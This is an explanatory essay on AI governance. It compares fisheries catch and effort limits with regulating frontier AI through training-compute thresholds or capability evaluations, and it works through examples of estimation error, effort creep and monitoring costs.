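# Input and output controls on AI development when capability evaluations are noisy

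## What do input controls and output controls limit?

An input control limits the resources that go into an activity, and an output control limits what comes out. Fisheries managers use both. A government that wants its fleet to leave enough cod in the water for the stock to renew itself can cap the number of days boats spend at sea, which is an input control, or the tonnes they land, which is an output control. Either cap can be used alone, leaving the other quantity unrestricted. The government cares about the fish still in the sea, but nobody can count those, so it has to limit days at sea or tonnes landed instead.

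The Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of Denmark in the North Atlantic, tried both types of control within three years. Pope describes the change in *Input and Output Controls*, a chapter of a guidebook from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The islands introduced catch limits, an output control, in 1994. Some fleets misreported their catches, and the industry rejected the system. In 1996 the government replaced it with an input control, limits on days at sea, for all but the largest vessels.

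The regulator of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most advanced models, has a comparable choice. It can limit training compute (computing power), measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Or it can leave compute unrestricted and limit the model's capability, meaning what it can do when tested. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. It identifies compute as the easiest to govern because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

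### Why an open fishery takes too much

A fish stock is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people from using it and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Open access, where anyone with a boat may fish, usually leads to too many boats. The standard explanation comes from *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954), which traced most of what people call overexploitation to the fact that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent". Rent here means the surplus left after paying for boats, fuel and labour. The owner of a good field can charge farmers to use it, which limits their number. Nobody can charge for access to an open fishery, so the surplus attracts more boats until it is gone.

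Suppose that a boat costs 100 a year to run, including wages, and that each boat's yearly catch is worth 300 minus 10 for every boat in the fleet, since a larger fleet thins out the stock. With ten boats, each lands fish worth 200 and makes a profit of 100, so the fleet makes 1,000. An eleventh boat would make a profit of 90, so its owner has good reason to join. But it would also reduce the profit of each of the other ten by 10, a total loss of 100 that the newcomer does not bear, so the fleet's profit would fall by 10. Boats keep joining until there are twenty, each landing fish worth 100 and just covering its costs. The total catch is then worth 2,000, the same as with ten boats, but the fleet's profit has fallen from 1,000 to zero.

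Pope warns that the outcome can be worse, because a stock under enough pressure can lose the ability to reproduce itself and collapse. Pope also warns that cheaper fuel or higher fish prices will draw in still more boats. The damage comes from the lack of any rule about who may take how much, and collapse is not inevitable even where many people share a resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that share a simulated energy reserve, cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can sustain a shared resource through monitoring and graduated penalties.

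The comparison with AI is looser here, because training a model does not use up a stock as landing a cod does. The incentive is still similar. A developer keeps the gains from a more capable model but shares the dangers with everyone else, so its own interest may lead it past the level of capability that a regulator thinks safe. The regulators' positions are more alike, since both want to control something they cannot observe directly and have to choose a measurable proxy.

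### Tonnes and boat-days

A total allowable catch (TAC) is an output control that caps how much fish a fleet may land in a period, usually in tonnes per year. Managers often divide a TAC into quotas for countries, groups or single boats. Faroese boats, for example, have a quota of 6,306 tonnes of cod in Russian waters for 2026, according to Baird Maritime's *Faroe Islands and Russia finalise 2026 fishing quota agreement*. Despite the name, most TACs in practice limit landings, as Pope points out, so fish that a crew throws back dead do not count against them.

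A total allowable effort (TAE) is an input control that caps how much fishing a fleet may do in a period, measured, for instance, in boat-days or number of traps. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), a group of Pacific island states, use a TAE for tuna boats. According to records of a PNA meeting, the 2022 limit was based on 44,033 days, the level of effort in 2010. PNA (2026) announced in March that the members had adopted the limit for 2027.

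A boat-day is a less uniform unit than a tonne of cod. Under the PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025), a vessel shorter than 50 metres uses half a day of the allowance for each day it fishes, and a vessel longer than 80 metres uses a day and a half. Squires, Maunder and colleagues (2016), in *Effort rights-based management*, explain that a count of days is an incomplete measure of fishing effort, which also depends on the vessel, gear, fuel, labour and the skipper's skill. A limit on days leaves the owner free to spend more on these other inputs. The resulting rise in the catch per permitted day is called effort creep. Pope mentions a common guess that efficiency improves by about 2% a year, which would double a fleet's real fishing power in roughly 36 years with no extra boats.

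Catchability is the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. If one boat-day takes 0.01% of the fish, a TAE of 2,000 boat-days removes about 20% of the stock, ignoring the stock's decline during the season. That is 10,000 tonnes from a stock of 50,000 tonnes, or 20,000 tonnes from a stock of 100,000. A TAC of 10,000 tonnes removes 20% of the smaller stock but 10% of the larger one. So a manager who wants to take a safe share needs a good estimate of the stock to set a TAC, and of catchability to set a TAE.

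Neither limit has much effect if it covers only part of the fleet. Pope describes countries that controlled only their larger vessels, believing that small boats took little of the catch. Because the rule exempted small boats, that fleet then expanded, with modern equipment.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, describes two main ways to estimate a model's total training compute.

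One way is to count operations from the design of the model. For a standard language model the rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text, a word or part of a word, on which it trains. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, or four operations. If the developer goes over the same text several times, every pass counts. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, only those enter the formula.

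PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission puts its training compute at about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they reached in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 chip-days to train on chips with a top speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% of top speed, that gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

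Outsiders without these details have to guess at them, and their estimates can be far off. Epoch AI treats the estimates it is most confident in as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its speculative ones to within a factor of 31, both with 90% confidence. A developer with records of its own chips and data has to guess much less.

Even an exact count of training compute does not show how capable the resulting model is. That also depends on compute efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Compute efficiency is analogous to catchability in a fishery, and it rises as algorithms improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission, adds that newer models also gain ability by computing for longer while they answer a question, which a count of training compute does not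 include.

### Testing capability

A capability evaluation is a test used to estimate a model's true capability. For example, a tester might record how many of a hundred tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws the model completes. The score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, further training and running time that testers use to get the model's best performance. A model that fails a task after one plain request may complete it with a search tool and twenty attempts. Someone who wants to misuse the model will presumably make those attempts, so a regulator wants to know how well the model can perform with them.

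A capability threshold is a level of evaluated capability at which a restriction or safeguard applies. A rule might require a developer to add protections against misuse before releasing any model that completes more than 65 of the hundred tasks. A stricter rule might require the developer to stop training.

### Caps and triggers

People often confuse two kinds of limits on compute. A compute cap is the most training compute a developer may use. Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing such caps through physical limits on the networking between chips. A compute trigger is an amount of training compute above which a developer must meet certain duties. A developer that accepts those duties may train as large a model as it likes.

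The best-known number in this field is the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which is about 130 times the compute of the Commission's example model. Erben and colleagues explain that the provider of a general-purpose model above this threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act does not forbid such models, so critics who call the threshold an arbitrary ceiling on progress and supporters who praise the EU for limiting the size of models both misdescribe the rule.

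Setting a trigger too low also does less harm than setting a cap too low. A low trigger puts some harmless models through unnecessary tests and paperwork, while a low cap prevents anyone from building them. However, a trigger leaves the regulator dependent on evaluations, since the compute figure only determines which models must undergo them. The EU combines the two kinds of control in this way, using an input measure to select models and output measures to assess them. Squires and colleagues find that fisheries also increasingly combine limits on catch and effort, with one as the main control and the other as a supplement.

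### Two ways for a test to be wrong

Random error scatters scores around the true value, while bias shifts them all in one direction. Suppose the threshold is again 65 tasks and a model's true level is 70, so the safeguard should apply. Five runs of the test give 62, 75, 71, 66 and 76. A regulator who saw only the 62 would wrongly exempt the model, but the average of the five is 70, the true level. A single run here is typically off by about 6 points. Averaging divides this error by the square root of the number of runs, to about 2.7 points for five runs and 0.6 for a hundred.

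Now suppose that the testers write poor prompts, which lowers the model's score by 10 points every time. The same five runs give 52, 65, 61, 56 and 66, with an average of 60. More runs will only make the regulator more confident in 60, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. Bias can also raise scores, for example when the test questions have leaked into the training data. Repeating the test reduces random error, though the extra runs cost money. To remove bias, someone has to find the flaw in the test, and there may be no sign of it in the scores.

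In fisheries, an output control can fail badly when the estimate behind it is wrong. Pope gives the example of a total allowable catch set at half the fishable stock, which is not an unusually high share. If managers have overestimated the stock by 100%, the fleet may legally catch every fish. A limit on boat-days does not depend on that estimate in the same way, which is much of its appeal. A supporter of the Faroese system, writing in Fishing News, credits the switch to days at sea with solving the problems of "cheating and mistakes by scientists".

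After two decades of limits on fishing days, however, the cod and haddock stocks were severely overfished, according to *Fisheries policy in the Faroe Islands* (2018). The paper puts much of the blame on authorities who would not reduce fishing pressure, so the overfishing can't be attributed to the input control alone. But a limit on days protects fish only if managers know roughly how much boats catch in a day and adjust the limit as that changes. A compute cap has the same weakness, because it relies on an estimate of how much capability a given amount of compute will produce. A regulator who moves from output controls to input controls therefore replaces one uncertain estimate with another. When does a regulator who is likely to misjudge outputs do better by limiting inputs?

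## Why does the choice in a fishery depend on which quantity is more uncertain?

Fisheries scientists and economists have compared catch limits with effort limits for more than fifty years, and much of their work leads to one rule. Since a TAC relies on an estimate of the stock and a TAE on an estimate of catchability, managers should choose the limit that depends on the better estimate. Squires and colleagues explain the difference with one equation:

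C = q × E × B

Here C is the catch, q is catchability, E is effort and B is the stock, measured by weight. The product q × E is the share of the stock that the whole fleet takes. Call that share the fishing rate, F. A manager with a target for F can set either limit from it:

TAC = F × B

TAE = F / q

Both formulas contain F, so a badly chosen target makes both the catch limit and the effort limit wrong. *A contribution to the discussion of the effects of error* (Pope and Garrod, 1973) gives the example of cod off eastern Canada, where the best fishing rate depended on how many cod died of natural causes. If managers estimated the natural death rate at 0.2 a year when it was really 0.1, they would aim for a fishing rate of 0.4 and produce about 0.5, when the best rate was 0.3.

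Now suppose the target is right and the other estimates are wrong. Managers want the fleet to take 20% of a stock they estimate at 100,000 tonnes, and they estimate that one boat-day takes 0.01% of it. They can set a TAC of 20,000 tonnes or a TAE of 2,000 boat-days. If the stock is really 80,000 tonnes, a fleet that lands its full TAC takes 25% of the fish. A fleet with 2,000 boat-days still takes 20%, or 16,000 tonnes.

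If the managers are right about the stock but each boat-day takes 0.0125% of it, a quarter more than they thought, 2,000 boat-days remove 25,000 tonnes, or 25%. Under the TAC the fleet reaches 20,000 tonnes after 1,600 days and has to stop, so it takes the intended 20%.

In general, the share that the fleet takes is

under a TAC: F × (estimated stock / true stock)

under a TAE: F × (true catchability / estimated catchability)

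A manager who wants to stay close to the target should pick the limit whose ratio is likely to stay closer to one. Errors that leave the catch below the target lose the fleet money instead of depleting the stock. If the stock is 125,000 tonnes, a TAC of 20,000 tonnes takes only 16% of it, and the fleet gives up 5,000 tonnes that it could have landed within the target.

### Why an effort limit corrects itself

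Under an effort limit, the catch falls when fish are scarce, even if nobody has noticed the scarcity, because each boat-day lands less. Squires and colleagues call this automatic feedback, and it is why they consider effort limits less risky where managers cannot work out the state of the stock.

The feedback matters more each year. Suppose the fish left after each season increase by a quarter before the next one, so a stock fished at 20% stays the same size. The true stock is 80,000 tonnes, and managers set a TAC of 20,000 tonnes and never revise it. The fleet takes 25% in the first year, leaving 60,000 tonnes, which grow back to only 75,000. The next 20,000 tonnes are therefore a larger share of the stock. By the fifth year the fleet is taking 39%, and at the start of the eighth year fewer than 5,000 tonnes remain, all of which it may legally catch. Under a TAE of 2,000 boat-days, the stock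 would have stayed at 80,000 tonnes.

An error in catchability does less damage over the same period. If the true stock is 100,000 tonnes and the fleet takes 25% a year instead of 20%, the stock shrinks by about 6% a year, and about 64,000 tonnes remain at the start of the eighth year. Both fleets overshoot by the same amount in the first year, but only the TAC's error grows. Real stocks often grow back faster when they are thinner, which would slow both declines. Managers can stop the TAC's error from growing by re-estimating the stock every year, but they have to pay for that work. Pope and Garrod note that catch quotas need this yearly adjustment, while managers can set an effort quota for a longer period.

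The correction depends on catchability staying the same when the stock shrinks. Squires and colleagues give a more general version of the equation, in which the catch depends on B raised to a power b. If b is 1, halving the stock halves the catch. If b is 0.5, because crews can still find the remaining schools of fish, halving the stock reduces the catch by only 29%, and the share of the stock taken rises from 20% to 28%. If b is 0, the catch does not fall, and the effort limit acts like a fixed TAC. Johannesen and Skonhoft (2009), in *Growth and Measurement Uncertainty in an Unregulated Fishery*, write that b may be well below 1 for many stocks, especially those that school.

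Pope and Garrod found signs of this in cod, which people had not expected to behave like a schooling fish. In the north-east Arctic and off West Greenland, catchability rose as the stock declined. They suggest that a smaller stock occupies a smaller area, so the same number of boats fishes it more intensively. An effort limit therefore corrects itself least well when a stock gathers in a shrinking area, and the manager may get little warning of the decline from the boats' catches.

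### How well managers know the stock and the catchability

Squires and colleagues say the absolute size of a stock is notoriously difficult to estimate. It is easier to tell whether a stock has grown or shrunk than to say how many tonnes it contains. The estimate can be wrong because the survey miscounted the fish, or because the stock changed after the survey, for instance when few young fish survived. Johannesen and Skonhoft treat these as separate problems. They also describe a study by Sethi and colleagues (2005), who found that uncertainty significantly affected the best number of fish to leave in the sea only when measurement error was high. Better surveys reduce measurement error but not the natural variation in the stock. An effort limit gives some protection against both.

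Chance variation in breeding affects the size of short-lived stocks most. A squid stock may consist almost entirely of one year's young, so a bad breeding season can leave it far below the forecast. A cod stock contains fish of many ages, so one poor year changes the total much less. Squires and colleagues therefore favour effort limits for short-lived species whose breeding success varies a lot, and catch limits for stocks that contain many age groups and change slowly.

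Catchability is also hard to estimate. Pope and Garrod compared estimates for several national fleets, mostly from the 1950s and 1960s. For fleets that fished specifically for cod and took a large part of the catch, catchability typically varied by 15 to 20% around its average. For fleets that caught cod more opportunistically, it varied by about 50%. The variation also depended on the unit of effort. For the largest Soviet trawlers off Labrador, it was 22% when Pope and Garrod measured effort in hours of fishing but 32% when they used days on the fishing grounds.

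Some of the variation in catchability has causes other than the boats. Off West Greenland, catchability increased about fourfold in a decade, which scientists had attributed to more efficient trawlers. But Pope and Garrod found the same rise for Portuguese dories, small boats that crews launch from a larger ship. The same dory vessels showed no such trend off Newfoundland. Errors in estimating how many fish the fleets killed may account for some of the apparent rise, but Pope and Garrod thought it was too large for errors to explain all of it. They concluded that the cod had become easier to catch.

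The two estimates are also less separate than the equation suggests, because managers often estimate the size of a stock from boats' daily catches, and that calculation requires catchability. In the earlier example, each boat-day takes a quarter more of the stock than managers believe. Managers relying on daily catches would therefore estimate a stock of 100,000 tonnes at 125,000 and set a TAC of 25,000 tonnes. That is 25% of the true stock, the same overshoot that the effort limit would have produced. The TAC avoids an error in catchability only if managers have another way to estimate the stock, such as a research vessel's survey.

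Pope and Garrod worked this problem out for real stocks, with quotas based on the previous year's catch and effort data. For herring on Georges Bank, off New England, they used a target fishing rate of 0.48. A catch quota would most probably have produced a rate between 0.14 and 0.82. An effort quota in days fished, adjusted for the fleet's learning, would most probably have produced a rate between 0.24 and 0.72, which is closer to the target but still up to 50% off.

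Pope and Garrod did not recommend effort quotas in every case, however. An effort quota is more accurate if it uses the best available measure of effort, but governments tend to choose measures that are easy to enforce, such as days on the fishing grounds. Pope and Garrod expected that catch quotas would often do better than effort quotas based on such measures. The choice therefore depends on the uncertainty in the unit that the rule uses, which may be much larger than the uncertainty in the best unit that scientists could devise.

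### Constant catch or constant effort?

Economists asked instead which limit would earn the fleet more money over good and bad years. Hannesson (1992), in *Strategies for Stabilization Constant Catch or Constant Fishing Effort?*, points out that a fishery typically cannot stabilise both its catches and its fishing activity. In poor years, crews have to work longer to keep the catch constant, or accept a smaller catch if they keep their effort constant.

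Suppose the stock is equally likely to be 80,000 or 120,000 tonnes, and one boat-day takes 0.01% of it, as the managers believe. With 2,000 boat-days, the fleet lands 16,000 tonnes in a poor year and 24,000 in a good one, or 20,000 on average. To land 20,000 tonnes every year, it needs 2,500 boat-days in a poor year and 1,667 in a good one, or 2,083 on average. The constant catch therefore takes about 4% more effort for the same average landings, because the extra days in poor years outnumber the days saved in good years.

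A constant catch brings in more revenue than constant effort if large landings push down the price. Suppose a tonne sells for 1,000 when the fleet lands 20,000 tonnes, for 1,040 when it lands 16,000 and for 960 when it lands 24,000. Constant effort brings in 19.84 million a year on average, against 20 million for the constant catch. With these numbers, constant effort is more profitable once the cost of fishing exceeds about a fifth of revenue.

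*Fisheries Instrument Choice under Uncertainty* (Kompas, Che and Grafton, 2008) summarises how the argument developed. *How to set catch quotas* (Hannesson and Steinshamn, 1991) compared the two limits in a single-period model in which only the stock was uncertain. It found that, under reasonable assumptions, a TAC led to both higher expected revenue and higher fishing costs, as in the example above. Quiggin (1992) replied in a note with the same title, using the same model to show that some constant level of effort earns more than a fixed catch if each year's stock is an independent draw from the same distribution.

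That comparison was slightly unfair to catch limits, because the manager with a TAC faced an uncertain stock while the manager with a TAE knew exactly what a day of fishing would achieve. Danielsson (2002), in *Efficiency of Catch and Effort Quotas in the Presence of Risk*, added uncertainty about catch per unit of effort, for example the kilograms that a boat lands in a day. Catch per unit of effort is C / E, which equals q × B, so when the stock size B is known, the only uncertainty is in the catchability q. Danielsson found that the more catch per unit of effort varies relative to the growth of the stock, the stronger the case for a TAC. This argument about money leads to the same rule as the argument about fishing rates.

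### Prawns in northern Australia

Kompas and colleagues then applied the rule to the Northern Prawn Fishery, which stretches along about 6,000 kilometres of Australia's tropical coast and had 95 trawlers in 2004. The government regulated inputs by limiting the number of boats and the amount of gear, and by closing the fishery in certain areas and seasons. The study covers the two main species of tiger prawn, brown and grooved, over a planning period of 50 years.

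Each year of the model begins with the prawns that survived to spawn. The number of young they produce follows a curve that the biologist Ricker published in 1954:

young prawns = a × S × e^(−b × S)

where S is the number of spawners. The number of young rises with S at first, but falls once the spawners become too numerous. For brown tiger prawns, counted in millions, a is 14.41 and b is 0.0096, so 15 million spawners produce about 187 million young. The fleet then catches a share of the prawns. More boat-days increase the catch, but by less and less, since it cannot exceed a ceiling that depends on the number of young. The survivors spawn the next generation.

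Prawns sell for about A$30 a kilogram, and the price hardly falls when the catch is large. Wages and materials take 51% of revenue, and each standard boat-day costs another A$2,064 for repairs, fuel and other expenses. The manager chooses a path for either the yearly catch or the yearly effort to maximise total expected profit, and has to set the limit before finding out how many prawns there are or how well the boats will catch them.

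To measure the uncertainty, Kompas and colleagues fitted their equations to yearly data from 1971 to 2000 and looked at how widely the data scattered around the fitted curves. For the relationship between spawners and young, the standard deviation was 21% for brown tiger prawns and 16% for grooved tiger prawns. For catch per unit of effort, it was 26% and 23% respectively. They then ran the model with these errors and with several variations, including one that swapped the two sets of errors. The table gives the expected undiscounted profit over 50 years, in millions of Australian dollars, with its standard deviation in brackets.

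| Errors in the model | Catch limit (TAC) | Effort limit (TAE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 732 | 732 |
| As estimated from the data | 658 (40) | 645 (152) |
| Stock only | 661 (31) | 670 (46) |
| Catch per unit of effort only | 728 (22) | 705 (145) |
| The two sets of errors swapped | 603 (55) | 615 (119) |

With no errors, the two limits give the same result, because a manager who knows everything can reach the best outcome with either. With the estimated errors, profits are A$13 million higher under the TAC, or about A$2,200 per boat per year. The TAC also leaves slightly more prawns in the sea in the long run, 330 million against 324 million. In the swapped case, where the stock is the more uncertain quantity, profits are A$12 million higher under the TAE. Average profits therefore follow Danielsson's rule in every row.

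The differences in average profit are small, though. Uncertainty costs this fishery A$74 million under a TAC and A$87 million under a TAE, so choosing the better limit recovers only a small part of the loss. When Kompas and colleagues discounted future profits at 3% a year, the rate that the Australian government used for public investments, the TAC's lead shrank to A$2 million, with expected profits of A$328 million under the TAC and A$326 million under the TAE. Surprises in the stock also reduce profit under an effort limit. With errors in the stock alone, profit under the TAE still falls from 732 to 670, because the fleet takes roughly the right share of the stock but catches less in a poor year.

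Which quantity was harder to predict is also less certain than it appears from the table. A standard deviation estimated from thirty yearly observations has a standard error of about 13% of its value if the errors follow a bell curve. For brown tiger prawns, the gap between the two estimated errors is 4 percentage points, about as large as its own standard error. The evidence of a difference is stronger for grooved tiger prawns, where the gap is 7 points. A manager applying the rule would therefore have to choose a limit using two uncertain error estimates.

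Even so, the measurements are worth having. The estimates suggest that the catch rate was even harder to predict than the stock. Someone who knew only that this was a prawn fishery would probably have chosen a TAE, because Squires and colleagues list shrimp among the short-lived species that suit effort limits.

### Higher profits or steadier ones

Profits vary much more under the TAE in every case with errors, including the two in which it earns more on average. With the estimated errors, the standard deviation of profits is A$152 million under the TAE, nearly four times the A$40 million under the TAC. Kompas and colleagues explain that a fixed effort overshoots and undershoots its target by more. The fleet's costs probably contribute too. Under the TAC, the fleet's long-run catch of about 2,060 tonnes a year brings in roughly A$30 million after wages and materials, and its boat-days cost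 about A$15 million. A 10% change in catch therefore changes yearly profit by about A$3 million, while a 10% change in effort changes it by about A$1.5 million. Because a TAC holds the catch steady and lets effort vary, this fleet's profit fluctuates less.

Neither control is therefore clearly better in the swapped case. The TAE earns A$12 million more on average, but its standard deviation is A$64 million higher. Someone who would give up more than about 19 cents of expected profit to reduce the standard deviation by a dollar should still choose the TAC. Kompas and colleagues doubt that cautious fishers would want the TAE here. They add that managers may also value a larger stock because it can better withstand environmental shocks, and the TAC leaves more prawns in the sea in this case too.

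*Output versus input controls under uncertainty* (Yamazaki, Kompas and Grafton, 2008) studied this trade-off under several kinds of uncertainty, using data from one of the world's largest fisheries. It found that the better limit depends on how strongly the regulator dislikes risk and how much weight it gives to profit compared with the amount of fish in the sea. Two regulators with the same data can therefore reasonably choose different limits. A regulator that mainly fears a collapse would also need to know how each limit affects the worst years, which is hard to judge from average profit.

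### What the models leave out

In the prawn model, surprises are random and cancel out over time, and the manager knows how large they tend to be. But real managers can overestimate a stock year after year. Their situation is then closer to the fixed TAC in the example above, where the error grew until the fish were gone. Pope and Garrod warned that such biases are hard to detect because they often result from incomplete data, and suggested choosing a course that would do the least harm under several possible assumptions. The prawn model also leaves out effort creep, which Kompas and colleagues expect to strengthen the case for a TAC.

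Kompas and colleagues set aside management costs and the different incentives the two limits create, which other economists had already studied. A TAC gives owners a reason to catch their quota as cheaply as possible, while a TAE gives them a reason to get as much as they can out of each permitted day. But Squires and colleagues quote a 2007 review by the consultancy MRAG, which cautions that the usual rule ignores the extra errors managers are likely to make in estimating and carrying out output controls. Including those errors would move the balance back towards effort limits, but the prawn study cannot show by how much.

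The model's largest assumption is that monitoring and enforcement are perfect, so a fleet with a TAC of 2,000 tonnes lands 2,000 tonnes, and a fleet with a TAE of 7,000 boat-days fishes for 7,000. Without uncertainty, the two limits give identical results only if this assumption holds. Hansen, Jensen and Russell (2006) argue that compliance may be a more important source of uncertainty than the biological and economic uncertainty in earlier models. They present evidence that violations are widespread in fisheries and involve a substantial part of the total catch.

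## What happens in a fishery when effort and catch are poorly monitored?

Hansen, Jensen and Russell were concerned with boats that break the rules, but a fleet can also obey every rule and still kill more fish than the regulator intended. A limit applies to something officials can record, such as days at sea or tonnes landed, and crews can often change how many fish die for each recorded day or tonne. They do this by making each day more productive under an effort limit, and by throwing fish back or leaving them out of the records under a catch limit.

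### More fish per permitted day

Economists call it input substitution when a limit on fishing days leads boat owners to buy bigger engines or wider nets. Effort creep also comes from general technical progress, such as better sonar, which would raise catches per day even without a limit.

*Technological development in fisheries management* (2014), a review of many commercial fisheries, estimates that new technology raises catchability by an average of 3.2% a year. At that rate, catchability would double in 22 years. SeafoodSource's *Study technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years* reports that Palomares and Pauly analysed more than 50 studies and found a slower rate of about 2%, the same as the guess Pope mentions. In the last section's example, 2,000 boat-days took 20% of the stock. After ten years of creep at 3.2%, 2,000 days would take 27%, and managers would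 have to cut the allowance to about 1,460 days to get back to 20%. At 2% a year, the fleet would take 24%, and managers would have to cut the allowance to about 1,640 days.

From 1985 to 2001, the regulator of Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery restricted a combined measure of vessel size and engine capacity, which made fishing more wasteful and did not stop effort creep. *Technical efficiency effects of input controls* (Kompas, Nhu Che and Grafton, 2003) used records from individual banana prawn boats and found that owners had switched to inputs the rule left free, particularly longer headropes, the ropes along the top of a net's mouth. It also found that technical efficiency, which compares a boat's catch with the most that a well-run boat could catch using the same inputs, fell as the restrictions tightened. *Development of methods and information to support the assessment of economic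 performance* (Kompas, Grafton and colleagues, 2009) estimated that efficiency fell from 75.1% to 68.2% between 1994 and 2000.

In 1987 the regulator made the prawn boats switch from four nets to two, which reduced their fishing power, but creep restored it within four years. When gear limits later replaced the limits on hulls and engines, Kompas and colleagues expected owners to go back to buying larger ones.

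Chapman and Cao's *An agent–based bioeconomic model of a fishery with input controls* estimates how much stricter a limit has to be to allow for such reactions. The model has six competing operators and uses data on tiger prawns from the same fishery. If the operators can invest freely in their boats, the season has to shrink to about 12 weeks to leave as many prawns as a single owner of the whole fishery would. If they cannot invest, 22 weeks is short enough. With free investment, cutting the season from 22 weeks to 17 reduces days fished by about 7% but total catch by less than 1%.

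A catch limit can set off the same race if boats compete for shares of it. In the halibut fishery of British Columbia, the government capped the total catch and the number of licences. But it had issued 435 licences when only about 300 boats were active, so the fleet could still grow. According to *Controlling excess capacity in common-pool resource industries*, by Squires, Jeon and colleagues, the active fleet grew from 333 boats in 1980 to 435 in 1990. Boats also carried more crew and fished for longer each day, so the fleet reached the catch limit sooner and officials kept shortening the season.

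| Year | Season (days) | Active boats | Catch (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 65 | 333 | 5.7 |
| 1985 | 22 | 363 | 9.6 |
| 1990 | 6 | 435 | 8.6 |
| 1991 | 214 | 433 | 7.2 |
| 1996 | 245 | 281 | 9.5 |

The catch per open day rose about sixteenfold between 1980 and 1990. In 1991 the government gave each boat its own quota. An owner no longer gained by fishing faster than the others, and the season lengthened to 214 days. The fleet shrank after 1993, when owners became able to trade their quotas separately from their boats.

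Effort creep can also hide the damage it does, because better equipment raises the catch rates that scientists use to judge the stock. *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* compares two measures of the catch rate over the last 40 years of a century-long record. The uncorrected measure suggested that lobsters had become 8% more abundant, while the one corrected for better traps showed a fall of 57%. Managers who relied on the uncorrected figure would have seen no reason to cut fishing.

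### Fish that never reach the records

High-grading means throwing back less valuable fish to save quota for better ones. Suppose a crew has a quota of 10 tonnes. Half of its catch is large fish worth 4,000 a tonne, and the other half is small fish worth 2,000 a tonne. If the crew lands everything, it earns 30,000. If it throws back the small fish and keeps fishing until it has 10 tonnes of large ones, it earns 40,000. High-grading is profitable if the extra 10 tonnes cost less than 10,000 to catch. The landing records show 10 tonnes either way, but if the discarded fish die, the crew has killed 20 tonnes.

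Crews also discard fish when they catch several species at once. A boat that has used up its cod quota but still has haddock quota will keep catching some cod, which it has to throw back. A government can ban discards, but then the boat must stop fishing while it still has haddock quota. Liu and Heino (2019), in *Evaluating effort regulation in mixed fisheries*, give this problem as one reason governments sometimes prefer effort limits in such fisheries.

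Kompas and colleagues consider high-grading a smaller problem than effort creep because it does not keep growing. The incentive to high-grade depends on the cost of fishing and the price gap between good and poor fish. A manager who knows what share of the catch is discarded can therefore lower the TAC once to allow for it, while effort creep requires a new correction every few years. Someone has to measure that share at sea, because landing records do not include it.

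Misreporting is harder to allow for, because the people responsible are trying to hide it. Even specialists know its scale only roughly. *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* (Agnew et al., 2009) puts illegal and unreported catches at between 11 and 26 million tonnes a year. Unreported catches also distort later catch limits, because scientists use catch records to estimate the stock.

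Accurate landing records alone would not have protected northern cod, the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador. Canadian managers set catch limits meant to let the fleet take roughly a fifth of the fish each year, but for much of the 1980s government scientists overestimated the stock. They relied partly on trawlers' catch rates, which stayed high because crews could still find dense groups of cod as the total declined. In 1989 a new assessment showed that the fleet had been taking far more than the intended share. The government cut the limit more slowly than its scientists advised and closed the fishery in July 1992.

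Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, warn that using commercial catch rates to track a stock creates a major risk of overestimating its size. Overestimation was not the only cause of the northern cod collapse. Canada had also subsidised its Atlantic fisheries to create jobs, according to Kompas and colleagues. By one estimate, 40% of the boats could have caught everything the fleet landed in 1970. After the collapse, adjustment programmes for the region's fisheries cost taxpayers more than C$3 billion in the 1990s.

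### What monitoring costs

Days at sea are fairly cheap to monitor. Officials can count the boats and require each to carry a satellite transmitter that reports its position. A catch limit takes more work. Inspectors have to weigh and identify fish at the ports, observers or cameras have to record what crews throw overboard, and scientists have to survey the stock before anyone can set the limit. Many governments do not survey their stocks regularly. *Management Effectiveness of the World's Marine Fisheries* found in 2009 that 61% of 209 national fishing zones carried out frequent assessments.

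The difference is smaller if the regulator wants to know how a day at sea affects the stock. *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality* draws on interviews about French, Danish and Basque fleets and concludes that details officials do not usually record, such as crew size, the length of net used per day and the number of winches, may substantially affect catch rates. A regulator who wants to correct for technological creep would have to track these too.

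Kompas and colleagues think enforcing catch limits probably costs about as much as enforcing effort limits, before counting the cost of effort creep. They add that fishers with individual quotas often pay for part of the monitoring, because cheating by others reduces the value of their quotas. An effort limit is therefore clearly cheaper only if the regulator just counts fishing days and accepts that boats will catch more per day over time.

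### Fishing days in the Faroes and the Pacific

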